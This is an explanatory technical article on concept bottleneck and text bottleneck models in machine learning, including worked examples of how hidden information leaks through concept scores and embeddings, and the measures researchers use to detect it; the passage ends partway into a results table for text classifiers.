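# Concept bottlenecks and text bottlenecks in large language models, and the information that leaks through them

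## What are concept bottlenecks and text bottlenecks?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes each prediction in two steps. It first estimates a short list of properties that a person can recognise and name, such as "mentions a high price" or "has black wings", and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. In a text bottleneck, one stage writes a passage in ordinary language, and the next stage works from that passage instead of the original input. Both designs are meant to help people oversee a model by making information pass through a form they can read. The intermediate values of an ordinary neural network are hundreds or thousands of numbers with no agreed meaning, so a doctor who wants to know why a network graded an x-ray as severe has very little to inspect.

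In 2009, some systems for recognising faces and animals predicted named attributes as an intermediate step. End-to-end networks, which go straight from raw input to answer, soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea for deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They used it to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from x-rays by first predicting ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 bird species by first predicting 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Later work on text builds on their definition, including *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), a design for auditing text classifiers.

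### The two-stage model, worked by hand

Let x be the input, c the true concept values that human annotators supply, and y the label to predict. A function g estimates the concept values from x, giving ĉ = g(x). A second function f, the label predictor, predicts the label from those estimates, giving ŷ = f(ĉ). The whole model is therefore f(g(x)). Because f receives only ĉ, the input can affect the prediction only through the estimated concept values. The concept layer is the part of the network that holds these values. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the usual construction, which places one neuron per concept between the features that an existing network computes and the final classifier.

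An invented restaurant review reads, "The lamb was superb and the waiter could not have been kinder. We went home a good deal poorer." The task is to predict the reviewer's star rating from three concepts. The label predictor is linear, meaning that it multiplies each concept value by a fixed weight and adds the results to a fixed number (here 2.5 stars).

| Concept | Estimate from g | Rounded to 0 or 1 | Weight in f |
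|---|---|---|---|
| praises the food | 0.9 | 1 | +1.5 |
| praises the service | 0.8 | 1 | +1.0 |
| mentions a high price | 0.4 | 0 | −1.0 |

With the current estimates, the prediction is 2.5 + 1.35 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 4.25 stars. Anyone can check the sum and see that food contributed more than any other concept.

A concept's value can be soft, meaning a probability or other graded score such as 0.4, or hard, meaning 1 for present and 0 for absent. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the choice as whether to apply a threshold to the probabilities. Rounding the three estimates at 0.5 gives 1, 1 and 0, and the prediction rises to 5 stars. Some designers instead pass on logits, the unbounded scores from which a network computes its probabilities. A concept can also have more than two categories. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*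 (2023), the concept "Food" in a restaurant review can be positive, negative or unknown. A soft value preserves the uncertainty in g's estimate, which helps f, but its many decimal places can also encode information other than the named concept.

The 0.4 in the table is a mistake, since the last sentence of the review is a complaint about the bill. A person who notices this can set the value to 1 and let f recompute the answer. This correction, called an intervention, lowers the hard version of the prediction from 5 stars to 4 and the soft version from 4.25 to 3.65. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions with an oracle that supplied true concept values. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. A person can also use interventions to answer "what if" questions, such as whether the model would still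 predict severe arthritis without the bone spur. An intervention changes the value inside the model, not the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, but correcting the swelling value can still improve the prediction.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) represents each concept with a vector, called a concept embedding, instead of a single number. For every concept, the network computes one vector for the concept being present (ĉ⁺), one for its being absent (ĉ⁻), and a probability p that it is present. The label predictor receives the mixture p·ĉ⁺ + (1 − p)·ĉ⁻. For the price concept above, that would be 0.4 of one vector plus 0.6 of the other, and an intervention that sets p to 1 would leave only ĉ⁺. Vectors can carry extra information that helps predict the label when the annotated concepts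 don't determine it, which is common. One test set, of face photographs, had six concepts for 256 classes. But a person who reads only the probabilities doesn't see all the information the label predictor receives, because the vectors vary from input to input even when the probabilities are the same.

### Three ways of training

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to shrink a loss, a number that measures its errors. A concept bottleneck model has two of them. The concept loss L_C compares ĉ with the annotators' c, and the task loss L_Y compares ŷ with y. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

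- Independent training fits g to the annotated concepts and fits f to the true concept values. The two parts meet only at test time, when f receives g's estimates for the first time.
- Sequential training fits g first, freezes it, and then fits f to g's estimates.
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c), where the weight λ sets how much the concepts count.

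Only joint training lets the task objective shape the concept values. Under sequential training, f can exploit any pattern in g's outputs, including accidental ones, but g is never trained on the label. Under joint training, the label in every example also helps train g. If a small change to the "high price" score improves the predicted star rating, it lowers the total loss, whether or not the review mentions a price, as long as the concept loss does not rise by more than the task loss falls. As λ shrinks towards zero, the scores no longer have to match the concepts they are named after, and the model becomes an ordinary network.

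On the birds, a standard network misclassified 17.5% of photographs. The joint bottleneck misclassified 19.9%, the independent one 24.0% and the sequential one 24.3%, so letting the task objective alter the concepts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy under any of the training schemes. However, when an intervention set all ten x-ray concepts to their true values, the independent model had a lower error than the sequential and joint models. A joint model with λ = 0.01 even got slightly worse with the true values, evidently because its concept values had come to represent something other than the named concepts.

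### Where a concept layer would sit in a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector using the tokens before it. After the final layer, the vector at the last position is the hidden state from which the model predicts the next token. In a large model, this state consists of thousands of numbers. An output matrix, the unembedding, converts it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. These steps can be separated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of networks, describes applying the unembedding to the hidden states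 of earlier layers to see which tokens score highest partway through.

A concept layer goes between the hidden state and the part of the model that computes the output. A text classifier with this layer turns the text into a hidden state, the hidden state into concepts, and the concepts into a label. This compresses the hidden state heavily, because it has far more dimensions than there are concepts. In a model that writes text, the concepts have to contribute to next-token scores instead of a label. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), for example, the concept neurons contribute linearly to those scores.

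### Two meanings of "text bottleneck"

The phrase "text bottleneck" covers two arrangements that give an auditor different things to read. The first is a concept bottleneck model in which a language model scores a text on concepts that designers phrase in words, and the final stage receives only the scores. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes Text Bottleneck Models, which work this way. To predict a review's rating, OpenAI's GPT-4 answers questions about the review, such as how it describes the variety of the menu. A fixed table converts each answer into +1, −1 or 0, and a linear layer weighs up to 30 of these scores to predict the rating.

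In the other arrangement, the text itself passes from one stage to the next. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) applied this to schoolwork. One language model reads a student's past answers and writes a summary, for example that the student adds well but has trouble multiplying by 6 or 7. Another language model receives the summary and a new question, but not the past answers, and predicts whether the student will answer correctly. The researchers also used simulated students, whose strengths and misconceptions they knew. When given perfect summaries of these students, GPT-4o predicted with 98% accuracy, which shows that a text summary can contain the information this task needs. Writing a good summary from raw answers was harder, and standard summaries often missed the misconceptions.

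Image classifiers can also use text bottlenecks, though in some the final stage receives more than the text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) had a frozen vision-language model write several captions for each picture, deleted class names from the captions, and trained a classifier on only the remaining text. In Yamaguchi and Nishida's *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, a model generates a written explanation before the prediction, but Cagliyan and colleagues point out that the classifier takes image features along with the text. Someone who reads the explanation therefore sees only part of the classifier's input. In *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models*, a vision-language model describes the concepts in prose, and a small extraction step converts the prose into concept values for a classifier.

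### Information, completeness and leakage

Arguments about bottlenecks depend on how much one quantity reveals about another. The usual measure is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose that half of all reviews are favourable. If the concept "praises the food" holds for exactly the favourable reviews, it determines the label, and concept and label share one bit. If praise for the food is equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, they share no information. If concept and label agree nine times in ten in both groups, they share about 0.53 bits, so a concept can support mostly correct guesses and still leave nearly half of the uncertainty. A layer's capacity can also be measured in bits. Thirty scores with three possible values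 each can carry at most about 48 bits, and a paragraph of free prose can carry many times that.

Completeness is the degree to which the named concepts contain everything the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a set of concepts as complete when I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the true concepts C are known, the input X adds almost no information about the label Y. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) defines a completeness score, which is the best accuracy attainable from the concepts minus the accuracy of random guessing, divided by the full model's accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. In the paper's example, there are several independent concepts, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.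 The full set of concepts scores 1, but removing any one of them lowers the score to 0 because the best prediction from the rest is no better than chance.

A side channel is a path from input to output that bypasses the named concepts, such as a group of unlabelled neurons beside the concept layer. Koh and colleagues suggested adding one where the concepts are incomplete, but noted that it prevents clean interventions on a single concept, because the extra path may carry that concept too. In the restaurant model, setting "mentions a high price" to 1 might barely change the rating if the side channel already carried information about the complaint.

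Leakage is information that reaches the final prediction through or around the bottleneck but is not part of the meaning of the named concepts or the plain meaning of the text. Ludan and colleagues use the word for a different fault, in which a concept merely restates the label. For example, the concept "is this review favourable?" restates the label in a model that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

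If nothing leaks, inspecting the layer shows everything the final stage could have used. In the restaurant model, the reviewer's dialect could then change the rating only by distorting one of the three concept values, and a person can check each of those against the review. Inspecting the layer does not show how g arrived at its values, and f may ignore some of them. An ordinary network does not offer this guarantee, so the common alternative is a probe, a small classifier that tries to detect a concept in the hidden values of a finished network. Koh and colleagues found that linear probes on a standard bird classifier got about 9% of concept values wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even a perfect probe would show only that a concept is present in the network, not that the prediction depends on it or on nothing else.

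Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe what an overseer loses when the condition fails. Their hypothetical model uses a local biopsy to predict concepts such as tumour grade, then recommends a cancer treatment based on those concepts. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. Training can therefore lead the model to encode some information about spread in the concept values. A clinician who reads the tumour grade is then misled about why the model recommended the treatment. Correcting a wrong grade is also unsafe, because it overwrites the hidden information about spread and may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

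## How do concept scores and embeddings carry extra information, and how is it measured?

Training pushes a soft concept score towards 0 or 1 but doesn't fix its exact value, so the score can still vary with other features of the input. The label predictor can learn to use that variation, even in a model that gets every concept right.

### A hidden bit in a correct score

Suppose a model sorts restaurant reviews into favourable (label 1) and unfavourable (label 0), with equal numbers of each. Its only concept is "mentions the weather", which is true of half the reviews in both groups. The true concept shares no information with the label, so a predictor that knew only the true concept would be right half the time. The first stage, g, produces these scores:

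| Review | True concept c | Score ĉ | Rounded score | Label y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions the weather, favourable | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| mentions the weather, unfavourable | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| no weather, favourable | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| no weather, unfavourable | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Every rounded score matches the annotation, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the unrounded score also determines the label, because 0.9 and 0.2 occur only in favourable reviews and 0.8 and 0.1 only in unfavourable ones. Therefore I(ĉ; y) = 1 bit, even though I(c; y) = 0. The four equally likely scores carry two bits in total, one about the weather and one about the label.

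A person inspecting this layer would take 0.8 to mean slightly less confidence that the review mentions the weather. Suppose that person confirms that an unfavourable review mentions the weather and replaces 0.8 with 1. The model was already right about the concept, but the label predictor now receives a number closer to 0.9 than to 0.8, so it switches its answer to favourable.

The hidden bit raises the concept loss very little. This loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that g gives to the true value, so it is 0.105 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.223 for 0.8. Giving half the reviews the less confident score raises the average concept loss by 0.059 but lowers the task loss from 0.693, the loss of a coin toss, to nearly zero. Under joint training, where λ is the weight on the concept loss, this lowers the total loss for any λ below about 12. If the two scores were 0.900 and 0.899,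 the limit would be about 1,200, although the label predictor would need larger weights to separate them.

This arithmetic fits what Parisini and colleagues found when they trained models with different values of λ. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, at a higher value for logits than for probabilities. Above a λ of about 10, models often learned the task poorly or leaked more.

### Experiments that established the effect

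*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* recounts two 2021 papers that documented leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found it under joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found it under sequential training, where g never receives the label.

Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. Its concept layer had only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4", and the researchers removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test images. Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so a model limited to them should have been right half the time, but this model was right about 69% of the time.

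*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* explains the result with points on a plane. The points form four clusters, two above a horizontal boundary and two below it, and the concept is whether a point lies above. The label is 1 for the farther cluster above the boundary and the nearer cluster below it, and 0 for the other two, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. But a classifier's score normally rises as points move from far below its boundary to far above it. A network trained only to predict the concept therefore gives the four clusters different scores, even though nothing in its training rewards separating the labels. From the lowest score to the highest, the clusters' labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1, as in the weather example.

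To detect any usable pattern in the scores, the researchers predicted each point's label from the three training points with the most similar scores. Soft scores gave 85.6% accuracy and hard scores 49.5%. In a second data set, where the concept was false for every point, soft scores gave 98.1% and hard scores 47.4%. On the digits without 3s and 4s, soft scores gave 67.3% and hard scores 50.5%. With the 3s and 4s included, hard scores reached 59.6%, close to what a model should achieve by knowing the answer for one digit in five and guessing the rest.

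A third set of points showed that hard concepts can lose useful information. Points with label 0 lay where the concept could not be determined, so uncertainty about the concept was good evidence for the label. Soft scores gave 99.7% accuracy and hard ones 51.9%. As a compromise, the researchers ran g repeatedly with random neurons switched off (Monte-Carlo dropout), rounded each result, and averaged the rounded values. This raised accuracy on the third set to 95.2% while leaving it at 49.7% on the first, where a higher figure would have meant leakage. Averaging the soft scores without rounding caused leakage again, with 83.7% accuracy on the first set.

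*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi and colleagues, 2022) linked leakage to incomplete concepts. Outside artificial data, concepts are usually incomplete, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025). Havasi and colleagues proposed models that pass on only rounded concept values. One version predicts the concepts one after another, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones.

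### Embeddings and long lists of concepts

Concept embeddings can hide the same bit completely. In the weather example, p, the probability that the concept is present, could be 0.9 for every review that mentions the weather, while the vector for "present" is (1, 1) in favourable reviews and (1, 0) in unfavourable ones. The displayed probabilities are identical, so a reader can't detect the label from them. An intervention that sets p to 1 still passes on the same vector, whose second coordinate encodes the label. Sixteen coordinates with two values each could distinguish 65,536 cases, and in practice each coordinate can take far more than two values.

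Parisini and colleagues argue that no choice of training settings fixes this, because the concept loss never applies directly to the vectors the label predictor uses. Giving the concepts more weight even tended to increase the information the embeddings carried about one another. For the same reason, the researchers do not accept good behaviour under intervention as evidence that an embedding model is interpretable.

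A long list of ordinary scores can leak information about the label even when no single score looks suspicious. A score that agrees with a balanced label 60% of the time carries only 0.03 bits about it. If the scores' errors are independent, a majority vote over 31 of them is right about 87% of the time, and a vote over 101 about 98%.

Correlated concepts can also make a hidden code easier to read. In the weather example, a linear label predictor that sees only the one score gets at most three of the four cases right, because the labels alternate along the scale. Suppose the bottleneck also has a second concept, "mentions rain or sunshine", with a hard value that is 1 for exactly the reviews that contain the first concept. Subtracting 0.7 times the second value from the first leaves 0.2 for every favourable review and 0.1 for every unfavourable one. A linear predictor can then recover the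 label perfectly, even though neither concept is related to it.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave one image classifier a list of random letter strings as its "concepts" and another a list of words from an encyclopedia article on Roman law. Both exceeded 85% accuracy on a task with 100 classes of everyday images. This is possible because many recent models compute concept scores as W_c·h, where h is the vector that an image network produces, and then compute class scores as W_f·(W_c·h). If there are enough varied concepts, W_f can be chosen so that the product W_f·W_c equals any linear classifier on h, and the names of the concepts have no influence on the answer.

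Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the part that computes the concepts, so that the two matrices no longer merge. Accuracy with random strings in place of concepts then dropped by about 25 points, to roughly 60% on 100 classes, while the model with relevant concepts reached 85.5%. The change therefore reduces the leakage but does not eliminate it.

### Why ordinary training leaves room for leakage

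Almudévar and colleagues argue that training a concept bottleneck does not remove the information that the concepts do not cover. Let z_j be the part of the layer that belongs to concept c_j, whether a single number or a vector. The concept loss rewards a high I(z_j; c_j), so z_j must contain the concept. But no term penalises I(z_j; x | c_j), the information that z_j holds about the input x beyond the concept. If z_j contained the entire input, it would satisfy the concept loss perfectly. The task loss also rewards any extra content that helps to predict the label.

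Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds the missing penalty:

loss = task loss + β · concept loss + γ · Σ_j D_KL( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here p is the distribution of z_j given the whole input, and q is its distribution given only the true concept. In practice the penalty reduces to the squared distance between the network's value and a fixed target, which is +3 when a binary concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Training also adds random noise to the values. In the weather example, the penalty would pull the value for every review that mentions the weather towards +3, whatever the review's label, and the noise would blur the small remaining differences.

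To test the method, the researchers withheld some known properties of each image from the concept list. They then measured how much the layer reduced uncertainty about those properties beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table gives results for MPI3D, a set of object images, and for the bird photographs.

| Model | Extra information, objects | Task accuracy, objects | Extra information, birds | Task accuracy, birds |
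|---|---|---|---|---|
| no concept layer | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| ordinary concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| concept embeddings | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| minimal, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the object images, the ordinary bottleneck held most of the extra information found in an unconstrained network, and the embedding model held more. The strongest penalty removed all of it, and accuracy collapsed because the listed concepts were not enough for the task. Some researchers defend leakage for this reason. The penalty barely reduced concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds. The penalty was much less effective on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, where the extra information fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

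Ordinary bottlenecks also held information irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, another synthetic image dataset, knowing the layer's output reduced uncertainty about the viewing angle by 20.6%, although the angle had no bearing on the label. The minimal models removed this information at every penalty strength.

On Shapes3D with the weakest penalty, the reading for the withheld colours was only 2.5%, but the model still identified every shape correctly, while models restricted to rounded concepts identified about 30%. The layer evidently still contained the label, so a test that looks for particular hidden properties can miss leakage of the label itself.

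### How far hard concepts help

Rounding erases the code in the weather example, since 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1. It also limits the layer's capacity, because k hard concepts carry at most k bits. Researchers disagree about whether information can still leak. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* states that thresholding prevents leakage completely, and Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by definition. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage with hard concepts, though it was weaker.

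Differences in how the label predictor is trained explain much of the conflict. The hard models of Parisini and colleagues use independent training, so the label predictor is never trained on g's outputs and cannot learn a code in them. Other hard models lack this protection. Suppose the detector for "mentions the weather" wrongly responds to phrases like "warm service" and "a sunny waiter", which are more common in favourable reviews. Its mistakes then carry information about the label, even after rounding. A label predictor trained on g's rounded outputs will learn to associate "weather" with good ratings. One such concept improves predictions only slightly, but the mistakes of several hundred irrelevant detectors can add up in the same way as the weak scores above.

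Rounding is still a severe restriction in practice. In experiments by Almudévar and colleagues, a model that predicts hard concepts one after another classified 24.2% of the MPI3D objects correctly, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary soft model, so nearly all of the soft model's success on MPI3D depended on leaked information. On the birds, the hard model was only two points worse. However, the hard model's scores before rounding held as much extra information as the soft model's, so rounding stops that information from reaching the label predictor but does not remove it from the network.

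### Measures based on mutual information

High accuracy is a poor measure of leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on images of simple shapes, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. They then replaced all the concept scores with the true values, which should have changed nothing. The model with λ = 0.1 lost no accuracy, but the one with λ = 0.01 lost 67 percentage points.

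This loss under intervention is a useful alarm, though good behaviour under intervention does not prove that leakage is absent. It also gives no indication of which concept is responsible. Parisini and colleagues therefore defined two scores that compare learned concept values with true ones. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is

CTL_i = max( 0, [ I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y) ] / H(y) )

where H(y), the entropy of the label, is the total uncertainty about it. In the weather example this is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. The interconcept leakage between concepts i and j is

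ICL_ij = max( 0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)·H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)·H(c_j)) )

ICL is positive when, for example, the scores for "praises the food" and "praises the service" rise and fall together more closely than the two kinds of praise do in real reviews. A model's overall CTL and ICL are averages over its concepts.

Across six artificial data sets, the correlation between CTL and the loss of accuracy under intervention ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. Both scores stayed close to zero for hard models. An older measure, the oracle impurity score, trains small networks to predict each true concept from the learned value of another. Its correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.82, and it was substantial even for hard models. Almudévar and colleagues had better results with the older measure when they compared model designs. Its ranking of the designs correlated with the amount of hidden information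 at between 0.66 and 0.90.

Parisini and colleagues also used their leakage scores to look for causes of leakage. When they removed about a third of the concepts from three tasks, the best accuracy attainable from the true concepts fell from 100% to between 66% and 79%, and leakage rose in eight of nine comparisons. They also tested a linear label predictor on tasks where the true rule was non-linear, with the concept list complete. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons, evidently because the concept scores encoded part of the calculation that the label predictor could not do.

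CTL and ICL miss some leakage because they measure concepts only singly or in pairs. Suppose two concept scores each vary slightly between a higher and a lower level, and the levels match in favourable reviews and differ in unfavourable ones. If each level is equally common, neither score alone predicts the label, and the two scores are independent. CTL and ICL are then both zero, although the two scores together determine the label. CTL is also a net figure, so it is zero for a poor concept detector that loses some legitimate information about the label and gains an equal amount of leaked information.

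Makonnen and colleagues consider all the concepts together. They define leakage as the information that the scores add about the label once the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

One way to estimate leakage is to train two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and another that also receives the concept scores, and take the difference between their average losses. On artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates generally fell when the true leakage fell, but their size and stability depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for a real amount of information. The estimate will be too low if the second classifier misses information that the scores encode in a complicated way. The measure also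 ignores extra information unrelated to the label, such as the angle of view in the Shapes3D images.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use nearly the same formula, with hard concept values in place of c, but they also locate the leak. They first train a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, on hard concepts. Each final group of examples, called a leaf, contains cases that the tree has stopped dividing. They then check whether the soft scores can divide the leaf further. The leakage at that point is the reduction in uncertainty:

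leakage ≈ H(y_s) − [ (|s₁|/|s|)·H(y_s₁) + (|s₂|/|s|)·H(y_s₂) ]

where s is the leaf, s₁ and s₂ are the two new groups, and |s| is the number of examples in s. In the weather example, the leaf of reviews that mention the weather is half favourable and half unfavourable. Asking whether the score exceeds 0.85 separates them completely, a gain of one bit. An auditor can therefore learn which cases the leak affects and what threshold the model uses. But the method considers one score at a time, so the code of matching and differing levels would show no gain at the first division.

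### Measures based on accuracy

Another approach is to ask whether a model performs better than its concepts should allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

Λ = max( accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best possible predictor from the true concepts, 0 )

For the weather model this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The definition is easy to understand, but the best possible predictor is rarely known outside artificial data. Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt models with a side channel, which can legitimately exceed the limit. The measure also fails when the concepts are complete. The true concepts were enough for perfect accuracy in the two models that got every shape right, so Λ is zero for both, including the one that lost 67 points under intervention.

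Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, avoid part of this problem by testing subsets of concepts. They sort the k concepts by how strongly the true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, they train one linear classifier on the learned values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the true values. The difference between their F₁ scores, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, is gap_ℓ. Then

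LEAK = (1 / (k·Z)) · Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

where Z is 1 minus the average F₁ score from the true concepts, so that the maximum is 1. If the least relevant concepts predict the label well, their learned values must contain something extra.

The researchers compared models trained on human annotations with models trained on the judgements of vision-language models. The ordinary bottleneck trained on human annotations had LEAK scores of 0.18 on artificial shapes, 0.41 on celebrity faces and 0.10 on birds. On the faces, where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes, a model trained on a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers scored 0.99. It predicted labels just as well as the model trained on human annotations, so users would not have noticed the extra leakage from its label predictions.

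Low LEAK scores are harder to interpret. On the birds, a label-free bottleneck predicted species almost as well as the human-annotated one, with an F₁ score of 0.68 against 0.69. Its learned concepts matched the annotations far less well, scoring 0.25 against 0.91 on the researchers' concept score, but its LEAK score was only 0.01. The true bird attributes predict species very well, so there was little room for a positive gap, whatever the learned values represented. Debole and colleagues also note that their linear classifiers can miss non-linear codes. A linear test of independence, such as the one researchers have applied to an 8-billion-parameter language model, has the same limitation.

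Srivastava, Yan and Weng proposed a check on the label predictor in *VLG-CBM* (2024). The number of effective concepts is the average number of concepts that have a non-zero weight for each class:

NEC = number of non-zero weights in the label predictor / number of classes

Comparing models at the same small NEC removes the advantage of long lists. If a model may use only a few random strings per class, it can't assemble an arbitrary classifier from thousands of them. A short list also gives people explanations they can read. But NEC doesn't measure how much information passes through the connections it counts. The weather model, for example, uses a single concept and leaks the entire label. Debole and colleagues measured a LEAK score of 0.92 for a model of the VLG-CBM design on the celebrity faces.

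### A model that leaks around its concepts

All the measures that compare concept values with the label assume that the model predicts from those values. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) presents a benchmark that shows what happens when this assumption is false. Its images show cartoon robots of two types, and a known rule determines the type from features such as head and foot shape. Because the researchers wrote the rule, they could leave out a concept and trace the consequences. In one version, the concept list named only the six foot shapes that occurred in training, but the test images included ten.

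The researchers computed CTL and ICL for four designs trained on this incomplete list, using one training run of each:

| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| probabilistic embeddings | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Unless someone intervenes, the energy-based model predicts the label from an encoding of the image, not from its concept predictions. The concept values therefore don't have to carry extra information for the prediction, so they contain little of it and the model appears almost free of leakage. An auditor who relied on these two scores would rank it as the least leaky of the four designs, even though it bypasses its concepts.

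A high reading can also mislead, because information can be present without having much effect. The embedding model was not trained on robots with the four new foot shapes, but a probe trained on those robots' embeddings could tell pointed feet from flat ones with nearly perfect accuracy. Probes trained on the familiar robots were only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The embeddings contained the missing property, but in a form that was of little use to the label predictor, which had also been trained only on familiar robots.

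Skirzyński and colleagues also tested what each model relied on. They intervened by setting each concept to the model's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept is predicted present or absent, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing information that the rounded values don't contain. With concepts written by a language model, the ordinary bottleneck lost 7.8 points on the robots that the researchers intervened on, the same as when they supplied the true values. The energy-based model lost 42 points, because an intervention makes it predict from the concepts instead of the image. The test therefore detected the energy-based model's reliance on extra information, which CTL and ICL had missed. It requires no concept annotations, but it cannot detect extra information that remains in an embedding after the intervention.

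The same pattern appeared in a single training run on photographs of 25 bird species. A bottleneck with human-annotated concepts was right 39.6% of the time, and correcting every concept raised this to 70.6%. A label-free bottleneck started at 84.8%, and correcting every concept lowered it to 44.5%.

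## How are text classifiers built on named concepts?

Most of the experiments described so far used images. A text classifier has the same two stages, but human concept labels are scarcer than for images, because an annotator may have to read a whole document to judge one concept. Since 2023, designers have therefore used automatic methods, usually language models, to propose the concepts, label the training texts, or both. The information that can leak depends largely on where the concept values come from and whether the class label influences them.

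### A language model that answers questions about the text

In a Text Bottleneck Model, GPT-4 scores each text +1, −1 or 0 on up to 30 concepts, and a linear layer combines the scores. Ludan and colleagues find the concepts through a 30-round search that starts from an empty list. In each round, the system looks for training texts with similar concept scores but large prediction errors. If the list contains only "atmosphere" and "food quality", for example, a three-star review that praises both but complains about a short menu gets the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything. GPT-4 receives examples like these and proposes a new concept, such as "menu variety", with a question, a set of permitted answers, a guide to choosing among them and a number for each answer. A second prompt fixes problems such as ambiguous wording. The system then retrains the linear layer and keeps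 the concept only if predictions improve by a set margin on a sample of 100 training texts.

The researchers tested the method on twelve datasets, most with 250 training texts and 250 test texts. Three tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews, Amazon reviews and poems. Three others were to predict a number, either the rating in two collections of reviews (CEBaB and Yelp) or the severity of hate speech. The remaining six covered logical inference between sentences, news topics, patent categories, the purpose of scientific citations, fake news and partisan news. Some of the comparison models were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of the task. GPT-4's prompt instead included up to ten labelled examples.

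| Model | Sentiment accuracy | Squared error on numerical tasks | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0% | 0.593 | 82.3% |
| Text Bottleneck Model | 89.6% | 0.671 | 74.5% |
| GPT-4, up to ten examples | 84.0% | 0.783 | 76.5% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 82.5% | 0.866 | 71.8% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 79.1% | 1.123 | 67.1% |
| naive Bayes on word frequencies | 64.3% | 1.781 | 49.4% |

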